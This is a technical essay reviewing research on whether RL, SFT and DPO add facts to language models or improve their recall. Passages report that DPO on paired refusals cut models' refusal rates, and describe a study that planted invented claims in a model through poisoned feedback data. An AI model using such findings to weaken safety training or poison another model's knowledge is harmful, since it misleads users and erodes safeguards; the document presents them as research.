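Questions that a model never got right made up only about 18% of the training data, but they were the most useful. The easiest questions taught little because the model's answers to them were often all correct. If a model is right 90% of the time, all five of its answers will be right in 59% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. Right answers to hard questions are rare, but each gets more weight. A single right answer among five gets an advantage of 2, compared with 0.5 for each right answer when four are right.

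The average reward on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily. If a correct answer had a constant 0.5% chance of appearing on each try, it would appear at least once in 40 tries for only 18% of questions. But that chance can rise during training if early successes improve recall in general. Correct answers to other questions then become more common, and the model can be rewarded for those too.

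Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, observed this kind of spread in a much simpler setting. They trained small models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Of 210 reinforcement-learning runs, 138 did not learn to switch under any of the game's nine rules, and 53 learned to switch under all nine. In one run, the model never tried the other tool under one of the rules, but its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points because the rewards had reinforced a general skill. A run had even odds of learning this skill after about 35 groups with at least one successful switch.

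By that standard, the hardest factual questions could provide enough successes. Eight passes through 1,800 of them make 14,400 groups of five answers. If each answer had a 0.2% chance of being correct, about 140 groups would contain a correct answer. But the threshold of 35 comes from tiny models in an artificial game and may be quite different for factual recall.

### Unlocked or added

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model recall facts it already stores and does not add new ones. The experiment's design supports this conclusion well for the test questions. Training supplied no information about the facts being tested, so a model that began to recall them had probably stored them earlier.

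The failure on SimpleQA also fits this conclusion. Models of this size may not have stored most of the answers, so better recall would have little to retrieve. This is a likelier explanation than a lack of rewards, which Yang and colleagues blame because the models started with only 4–5% of answers right. A lack of rewards can't be the whole explanation, because training on other benchmarks supplied plenty of rewards and still barely improved results on SimpleQA. The hardest questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA also started with almost no rewards, yet they were the most useful for training.

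When the reward for a training question rises from zero, the model may be recalling a stored fact more often, or it may have guessed the answer once and stored it because of the reward. Neither the reward curve nor a test on other facts distinguishes these cases. The KL penalty would not have prevented new storage. With its coefficient at 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's original probability by e^1000 under the ideal policy, before rescaling, so the only practical limit was whether the model ever produced the right answer. A model guessing evenly among 366 days would hit Anya's birthday at least once in 40 tries about 10% of the time. Adding questions about a few hundred invented people to the training set would show whether the model retains such guesses.

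The experiment shows that the improvement on the test can be explained without reinforcement learning adding new facts, but it does not rule out that some were added.

Some of that improvement could also come from better guessing. A test question could share its answer with a training question if it asked about something else. For example, a training question could ask who created Hermione Granger, and a test question could ask who wrote the Harry Potter books. Training on the first makes the model more likely to answer "J.K. Rowling", which could help with the second even if recall is no better. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with known and unknown facts was stricter, since its test questions shared no answers with the training set.

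SFT should teach a model which answers are common at least as well as reinforcement learning does, so its gains give a rough estimate of how much guessing can add. On PopQA, SFT did almost as well as reinforcement learning, reaching 25.7% against 27.5% for OLMo and 22.1% against 22.3% for Qwen. PopQA asks about a short list of relations, such as occupation, genre and religion, so a model can improve substantially by learning the usual answers to each. On Natural Questions, which has more varied questions, SFT changed accuracy by between −0.7 and 2.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 13 to 16 points. Guessing the usual answers therefore probably explains little of the largest gains, unless SFT also damaged recall, which would have hidden some of its benefit.

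Guessing among a few plausible answers also does not explain the 6–13% of repairs very well. If a model were choosing among 20 equally likely answers, 128 samples would miss the right one only about 0.1% of the time. A more plausible alternative is that training changed the form of the model's answers. A model that always gave a year where the answer key required a full date would be marked wrong in all 128 samples. Training could correct the format without making the date any easier to recall.

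The researchers' check of the judge model suggests that form did matter somewhat. People graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted no answers that people marked wrong, but it rejected some that they marked right, 11 from before training and 5 from after. Correct answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count, but only from 56 to 64 by the human count. The samples are too small for a good estimate, but part of the measured gain seems to come from correct answers becoming easier for the judge to recognize.

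The form of the answers is unlikely to be the main explanation, however. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched the key exactly, which should teach the expected form even better, Llama reached just 32.1% on Natural Questions. They attribute the low score to how rarely answers earned a reward under such a strict rule.

### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated training and test facts more sharply. They counted how often the two parts of each PopQA fact, such as a film and its director, appeared close together in Dolma, a large open collection of pretraining text. For training, they used facts whose parts never appeared close together, and for testing, they used facts whose parts did so more than 100 times. Both sets included only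 facts that Qwen3-8B got wrong three times. The model had probably seen the test facts in pretraining but could not easily recall them.

The two sets also covered different relations. The 731 training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the 208 test questions asked about composers, parents, capitals and several other things. Learning that "drama" is a common genre would not help a model name a composer.

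| Training of Qwen3-8B | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| SFT on the answer key | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, answers sampled once | 2.40% |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, new answers in each epoch | 7.69% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, new answers for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, new answers for each update | 10.1% |

The score before training was 0% because the researchers had chosen questions the model got wrong. A model can fail three times by bad luck, so even an unchanged model might get a few of them right on another try. The SFT result suggests this effect is small. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, recalled 7.05% of its test facts after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after SFT.

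This is better evidence for improved access than the results on Natural Questions, because neither repeated facts nor repeated types of question can explain it. But 10.1% of 208 is only 21 questions, and 25 of the 208 asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which a model can sometimes guess. The training reward also gave full credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so naming several candidates could increase the reward. Qwen3 was not trained on Dolma, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts only approximate what a model has seen.

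The table also shows that training on the model's own answers helped little unless the model kept writing new ones during training. Learning from wrong answers made no clear difference, since rejection fine-tuning, which discards them, did about as well as GRPO when it used fresh answers.

Yang and colleagues disagree on this last point. They found that reinforcement learning clearly beat rejection fine-tuning, which they attribute to using wrong answers as well as right ones. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, because their version of rejection fine-tuning collected new answers only once per pass through the data, while Zhang and colleagues' successful version did so for every batch. Zhang and colleagues also had only 208 test questions, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

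### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with arithmetic, but it is less clear why it should help a model recall who wrote a certain book. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) showed that models do not reason about such questions as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by about one point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It did not help with mathematics, presumably because training had already taught the model to reason well there.

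They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with rewards that depended almost entirely on the final answer and did not constrain how the model reasoned. The table shows the share of questions for which the model's final choice contained the right answer. The last two columns instead show the share for which it matched the answer key exactly.

| | Contains answer, before | Contains answer, after | Exact match, before | Exact match, after |
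|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% | 6.0% | 18.2% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% | 7.5% | 17.0% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, exact matches rose about three times as much as correct answers did, so the model learned a lot about the form of the expected answer. The first two columns are the better measure of recall, and by that measure the change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

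Training on correct reasoning that the original model had written raised accuracy on TriviaQA only to 63.8%. SFT on bare answers lowered accuracy to about 26%, compared with 45% for the original model with its reasoning switched off.

Ma and Hewitt do not report removing test questions that repeated training facts, so Zhang and colleagues object that the gains could come partly from exposure to those facts. The smaller gains on the other benchmarks suggest that this exposure may explain some of the gain on TriviaQA, although gains normally shrink when the benchmark changes.

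The reasoning did not look much better after training. Its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered with an invented Pakistani writer, while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling. When asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the correct answer. Ma and Hewitt remark that the trained model sometimes seems just to guess better, and they see no sharp distinction between better guessing and better reasoning.

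Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps, using two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how the model uses what it has stored. With reasoning on, all three models did better on simple factual questions, and the advantage often grew as the number of samples increased to 100. For Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Reasoning did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that the models were not mainly breaking hard questions into easier parts.

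Reasoning can let a model find answers that it misses in 100 direct attempts, so a trained model that still beats the original on pass@k at large *k* has not necessarily gained any facts.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from having more tokens in which to compute. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy with a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase just once helped less. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

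The rest of the benefit seems to come from writing down related facts, which makes a stored fact easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less.

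Reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Calderon and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia facts and found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not reliably recall directly. Models only occasionally answered correctly about facts they did not seem to encode, and when they did, they may have inferred the answer or made an educated guess.

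Some facts belong to an explicit hierarchy, which a model can use to recall them. In a standard list of medical procedures, code 57.95 means the replacement of a urinary catheter and falls in the range 57.0 to 57.99. Zhang and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about such codes. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, got 54.1% right, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, got 77.8%. The researchers then told both models to recall the general category and structure of each code before choosing. V3's score rose to 71.7%, and R1's only to 79.2%. The instruction contained no medical facts, so V3 must have already stored much of the knowledge it had failed to use. R1's advantage cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the two models differ in other parts of their training.

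Training a model to copy a reasoning model's output did not transfer this ability well. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on answers written by R1 got 37.5% of the medical questions right, about the same as the ordinary chat version (37.9%). A version with its own reasoning training got 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the R1-trained model's wrong answers. In about 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" as if to reconsider, but never really gave up its first guess.

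### The parallel dispute over reasoning

Researchers similarly disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes the two sides. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models solve more problems than their base models in a single attempt (pass@1), but that the base models solve more when both get hundreds of attempts. The developers of ProRL, a prolonged training method, replied that longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang compared 20 trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points to accuracy, after subtracting the reverse cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that a base model could solve, within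 64 samples, all 29 math problems that training had fixed, though longer training did improve reasoning modestly. Neither side's results settle whether rewards can add facts, because a model can build a new solution from familiar steps but can't derive an arbitrary birthday that way.

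## What a pair of chosen and rejected answers can change

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but DPO learns from a fixed set of finished answers. Those answers can contain facts the model would never have guessed, so DPO can teach it facts that it could not learn from scores alone. However, DPO's loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to state those facts.

### From a reward to a pair of answers

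Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for π\*, the best model under RLHF's KL penalty, and solved it for the reward:

**r(x, y) = β log (π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)**

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. It says that a rater prefers the chosen answer *y_c* to the rejected answer *y_r* with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains depends only on the probabilities that the two models give to the two answers, and DPO trains the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible:

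**loss = −log σ(β · margin)**

**margin = log (π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log (π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))**

The margin is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected answer's. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

**β · σ(−β · margin) · [∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x)]**

The first term in the brackets makes the chosen answer more likely, and the second makes the rejected answer less likely. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the factor in front is β/2. As the margin grows, this factor shrinks, so the pair has less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the shrinking factor could make the model's output degenerate.

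### Text from outside the model

Suppose the chosen answer for Anya Briar Forger's birthday is "October 2", from an answer key, and the rejected answer is the model's own guess, "March 3". The term ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) then points in the same direction as an SFT update on the chosen answer.

When the rejected answers come from the model itself, DPO is even closer to SFT. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over a model's own answers, weighted by their probabilities, is zero because those probabilities always add up to 1. Early in training, the rejected half of the update therefore cancels out over many samples, which leaves the chosen half. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved a version of this for small β and rejected answers that the model keeps sampling as it trains, where DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers plus a KL penalty.

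One experiment tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been trained with SFT. One copy was then trained with DPO on fixed chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones, and another was given more SFT on the same chosen answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| | Before | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
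| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

The two methods gave nearly the same results, but none of these benchmarks measures whether a model learned particular facts from the chosen answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the DPO update into the part that comes from chosen answers and the part that comes from rejected ones. It also found that the chosen part accounted for most of the model's movement toward its target answers.

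In ordinary post-training, the chosen answers often come from outside the model being trained. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes how UltraFeedback's creators had different language models answer each prompt and used GPT-4 to pick the chosen and rejected answers. The developers of Tülu 3 built their preference data similarly, using 271,000 prompts and answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that trains on such pairs will probably encounter some facts it has never stored, though nobody selected the pairs to teach those facts. Each fact may appear only once or twice, and a model rarely retains a fact after so few exposures.

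Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure was instead to sample both answers from the reference model and have people choose between them. If the answers came from another source, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers, so that DPO would start from a model resembling that source. In that case, this supervised fine-tuning exposes the model to any unfamiliar facts in the chosen answers before DPO begins.

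### Text from the model itself

If the model wrote both answers, nearly all the new information is in the label. Suppose the model is equally likely to guess any of 366 days as Anya's birthday. A pair of guesses will include the correct date, October 2, about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time both dates are wrong, but one is still labeled as chosen, and training on the pair makes that date more likely. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would give both wrong guesses the same score and leave the model unchanged. Developers who use DPO and know the right answer can avoid the problem by discarding pairs that don't include it.

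Sampled pairs are much more useful for a fact the model has stored. If the model gives the correct date, October 2, a probability of 20%, about 32% of pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer, and a rater who knows the date can tell them apart. But standard DPO samples pairs only once, before training, so they stay the same even if the model gets better at recalling the date. Lambert describes online variants that keep generating answers during training, and gives the use of old answers, or answers from other models, as a likely reason DPO often does slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

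### What the contrast adds

A comparison can also teach a model something that neither answer shows on its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with bold section headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, DPO changed almost nothing.

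They found a milder effect on general quality when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5. On MMLU, which tests knowledge among other things, SFT lowered the score from 71.8 to 65.7, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 72.0.

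This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered far more than the quality of the rejected ones. But the rejected half of the update cancels out only if the rejected answers come from the model being trained, and Geng and colleagues used rejected answers from other models. They also found that the chosen answers could not be much worse than the model's own.

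The extra gain from contrasting two answers is probably small for arbitrary facts. A model can learn to use more headings, or perhaps to reason more carefully, and go further in that direction than its examples do. It can't extend the difference between October 2 and March 3 in the same way, or use it to work out anyone else's birthday. To learn Anya's birthday, the model still needs the right date in the pair.

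### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Even when the pair includes the right date, DPO may not make the model more likely to state it, because the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose that β = 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −5 | −15 |
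| Margin | 0 | 8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |

The rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the chosen answer's by only 2, so the margin is 8 and the loss is −log σ(0.8), or 0.371. The DPO loss has clearly improved, even though the chosen answer is now about seven times (e²) less likely than before. Under SFT, the loss on the chosen answer would have risen from 20 to 22.

It may seem odd that an update designed to raise the chosen answer can lower it. The reason is that both answers depend on the same weights. Write *g_c* and *g_r* for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The first small step moves the weights by η(β/2)(g_c − g_r), where η is the learning rate, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

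**η(β/2) · (‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩)**

Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If they overlap enough that g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖², a small gradient step makes the chosen answer less likely. The margin between the two answers still grows, because its change is proportional to ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is positive whenever the gradients differ.

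In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it occurs even with a single prompt and one-word answers. They gave three small models a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one reply over another. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of it moved to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", however, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

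They explain this through the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. The update favors tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or opposite meaning.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. It has the same form as the calculation above, with summed hidden states in place of gradients:

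**similarity = ⟨h_c, h_r⟩ − ‖h_c‖²**

They sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

In the most serious case, researchers used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, and the models refused less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written both answers in each pair, and in more than 70% of pairs both were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and much of the lost probability went to answers that complied. When the researchers used a separate dataset, with pairs of clearly different answers written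 by other models, the chosen answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall.

Razin and colleagues did not test factual questions. If two answers state different birthdays in otherwise identical sentences, their hidden states are likely to be similar too. Training could then make both dates less probable and a third more probable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier reports that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that few answers to such questions are correct. When the question is someone's birthday, only one date is correct, so any probability that date loses to others goes to wrong answers.

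### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs. During training, they regularly measured the probability of many answers to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. During SFT, the chosen answer's average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, every answer they tracked became less likely, and the probability of the rejected answers fell fastest.

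The missing probability had gone to the tokens that were already most probable. Ren and Sutherland call this shift the squeezing effect. At each position in the chosen answer, they took the model's most probable next token, given the answer up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a bigger increase than SFT had produced for the chosen answers.

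Suppose a model gives four dates, each a single token, the probabilities in the table, and October 2 is correct. If training applies only the downward push on a rejected date, with a step size of 1, the rejected date's score falls and each other date's score rises in proportion to that date's own current probability.

| | Before | After rejecting July 1 | After rejecting March 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
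| March 3 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| October 2 (correct) | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| May 9 | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| July 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Rejecting July 1, which the model was already unlikely to say, makes its most common error, March 3, even more common and the correct date less likely. Rejecting March 3 makes the correct date more likely. A complete DPO step also pushes the chosen answer's probability upward, which would counteract the effect of rejecting July 1, but in the experiments this push is often too weak.

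This is an argument for taking rejected answers from the model itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why DPO often works better on a model's own samples than on answers from other sources. But sampling from the model isn't enough to prevent displacement, which was severe in the refusal experiment even with sampled answers. The rejected answer should be one the model is likely to give, but it should also differ clearly from the chosen one.

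Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a reason for displacement in the DPO loss itself. The loss follows from the RLHF objective, whose penalty covers all possible answers, but they proved that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The best model under this second objective cuts the probability of each answer in a pair to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original value if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the chosen answer has become more likely.

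More training may not correct the problem either. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs to prefer some summaries of Reddit posts to others. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept getting less likely in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, but only 34.7% after four. Repeating a fact is the usual way to make a model retain it with SFT, but repetition with DPO can make the chosen answer steadily less likely.

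### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss:

**loss = −log σ(β · margin) − λ log π_θ(y_c | x)**

The SFT term in this loss rises when the chosen answer's probability falls. In the experiment with refusals, this term prevented the drop. If a model learns a new fact under this loss, though, SFT may account for much of the learning, so an experiment needs a comparison with SFT alone.

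The added SFT term may also only keep the chosen answer's likelihood steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, with λ = 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The chosen answers' likelihood stayed about the same, and more than 96% of the increase in the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy fell by 30 points on a task the pairs did not cover, choosing one of five labels for a question, but barely changed on extracting details from filings. The study was small and trained only 0.034% of the model's weights. It had no run without the SFT term, so it cannot show what the term contributed.

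Another option is to change the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, and refusal rates rose more than with an SFT term. For facts, this filter might remove some of the most useful pairs, in which the answers differ only in the date. Ren and Sutherland instead ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, to make the rejected answers less unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude chose them 60% of the time. This works when both answers are reasonable, but if the rejected answer is a false birthday, the SFT stage first teaches the model the error.

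Other remedies change the loss or the optimizer. Pipano and colleagues multiply β for each answer by π_ref/π_θ, so the penalty grows when a chosen answer becomes less likely. With this loss, the chosen summaries still lost probability, but much less, and only 4.21% of those that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so. The win rate against the original model stayed near 51% through all four epochs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reduces the effect with an optimizer that avoids sharply curved regions.

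Preventing displacement can make the model worse in other ways. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared several methods by how often a judge preferred their answers. Plain DPO won 16.8% of the time, and DPO with an SFT term won 8.5%. Cal-DPO, which adjusts the loss to keep the chosen answers likely, won 7.5%. These win rates depend heavily on style, so they don't show which model would get more facts right.

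### When style outweighs the fact

The chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually differ in more than one way. The chosen answer might be "October 2, 1996", taken from an answer key, and the rejected answer might be the model's own "Anya Briar Forger was born on March 3, 1988. Let me know if you have other questions!" The chosen answer is better because its date is correct, but it is also shorter and less chatty. The loss is the same whichever of these differences produces the margin.

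Across a dataset, preference optimization pushes a model much more strongly toward a shared style than toward any one fact. If the chosen answer is the shorter one in all 1,000 pairs about 1,000 people, every pair adds to the push toward brevity. Only one pair pushes the model toward October 2 as Anya's birthday. The others concern other people's birthdays, so they do little to help and may interfere. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the margin as approximately the sum of a factual part, which varies from pair to pair, and a style part that all pairs share.

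Differences in style can also weaken the training signal before the model learns the fact. The factor σ(−β · margin) starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, if the model separates the two answers by style alone and the margin reaches 30, the factor drops to 0.047, so each further pass through the data pushes the model toward Anya's birthday with less than a tenth of the original strength. SFT doesn't have this problem, because its loss stays high until the model gives the date a high probability.

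The problem is worse if the rejected answer is also correct. The model had already stored many of the facts in Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, and about two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the answer key. If the model writes "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and the key has only the date, standard DPO lowers the probability of the full sentence, including the correct date. Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-debiased DPO is meant to cancel the shared style signal and leave the factual difference.

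The four methods get their text and information from different sources, and those sources largely determine what happens to a fact the model has not stored.

| Method | Source of the text | Source of the information | Effect on an unfamiliar fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, other models or an answer key | The text | Makes the fact more likely each time it appears; the model can learn it with enough repetition |
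| On-policy RL | The model in training | Scores for its answers | Nothing until the model guesses the fact, after which rewards can reinforce it |
| DPO on sampled pairs | The model before training | The choice between two answers, at most one bit | The fact is usually in neither answer, and training may reinforce a wrong guess |
| DPO on written pairs | People, other models or an answer key for the chosen answer; often the model for the rejected one | The chosen text and the contrast with the rejected answer | Pushes the fact up much as SFT does, but displacement can make it less likely and style can weaken the signal |

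## Experiments that tried to teach facts through preferences

Training on a chosen answer that states a fact should teach the fact much as SFT does, unless likelihood displacement lowers that answer's probability. Several teams have tried to teach facts this way. Their results can be judged by whether the model lacked the facts beforehand and whether, after training, it can answer reworded questions, state the facts in free-form answers and use them in further inferences. Comparing the results with SFT on the same answers also helps to show what the preferences added.

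### An invented animal

The clearest positive result comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether bad feedback can lead a model to state false claims. The researchers used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, on 2,000 examples of feedback. KTO works like DPO but uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of comparisons between two answers. Ordinary examples from UltraFeedback made up 90% of the data. The other 10% were about invented creatures such as the "wag", supposedly an animal from the African jungle, and the approved answers stated the invented claims outright.

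After training, the model picked the invented claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials, up from about 5%, and the claim appeared in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU, hardly changed, going from 63.2% to 62.9%. Its answers to open questions changed far less when the feedback was on text the model had generated itself.

The model cannot have known about these creatures before, and it described them in free answers, so the experiment passes two of the tests. It does less well on the other two. The open test questions, such as "What is a wag?", were almost the same as the training questions, and none required an inference, such as whether wags and lions live on the same continent. The judge model also counted any answer that treated the invented creature as real as correct, so a model that had learned only that wags exist, and made up the rest,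 would have passed.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that preference training can change a model's facts as well as its style. Their evidence supports this for a simple claim repeated many times in the training data. About 200 examples were about the invented creatures, and the approved answers all repeated the same core claim. At that rate, teaching 10,000 random birthdays would take two million examples. The study also didn't compare preference training with SFT. Zhao and colleagues found that SFT teaches a few categorical facts fairly easily if the data is in question-and-answer form, so SFT on the approved answers would probably have worked here too.

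### Replacing one fact with another

Replacing a fact, unlike adding one, requires a model to give up an old answer, and a preference pair seems well suited to this. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs for knowledge editing, which means changing single facts in a model while leaving everything else alone. The chosen answer is the new fact, and the rejected answer is whatever the model currently gives. The model generates a new rejected answer after every eight training steps, and training on a fact stops once the model gives the new answer. This took 29 steps on average and changed only one of the model's layers.

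They also changed how the model writes the rejected answer. Suppose a model is being trained to say that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy" instead of its usual answer, "Rosario, Argentina". Standard DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which could weaken the model's association between the city and its country. In the adapted version, the model predicts each word of the rejected answer from the preceding words of the new answer. After "Milan" it predicts "Italy", so "Italy" appears in both answers and cancels out of the margin, leaving only the city to change.

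The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after 100 edits that replaced true facts with false ones. The first column covers the edited facts, including reworded questions about them. The second covers questions that depend on an edited fact, such as reversed questions and one-step inferences. The third shows how well the model retained unrelated facts.

| Method | Edited facts | Dependent questions | Unrelated facts |
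|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one layer | 92.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Plain DPO | 88.5% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| Adapted DPO | 92.5% | 47.7% | 52.9% |

SFT taught the false facts as well as the adapted DPO did, and the model could use them about as often, but the adapted DPO did less damage to other facts. Rozner and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference model, and Kaplan and colleagues later got a similar benefit by adding a KL penalty to SFT. The adaptation mattered more as edits accumulated. After 500 edits, plain DPO scored 80.6% on the edited facts and 28.0% on unrelated ones, while the adapted version scored 92.8% and 47.8%.

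On Llama-3-8B, the adapted method also did better on dependent questions, averaging 40.9% against 31.5% for SFT. Preference training may therefore sometimes help a model use a new fact, but this result did not hold for every model tested.

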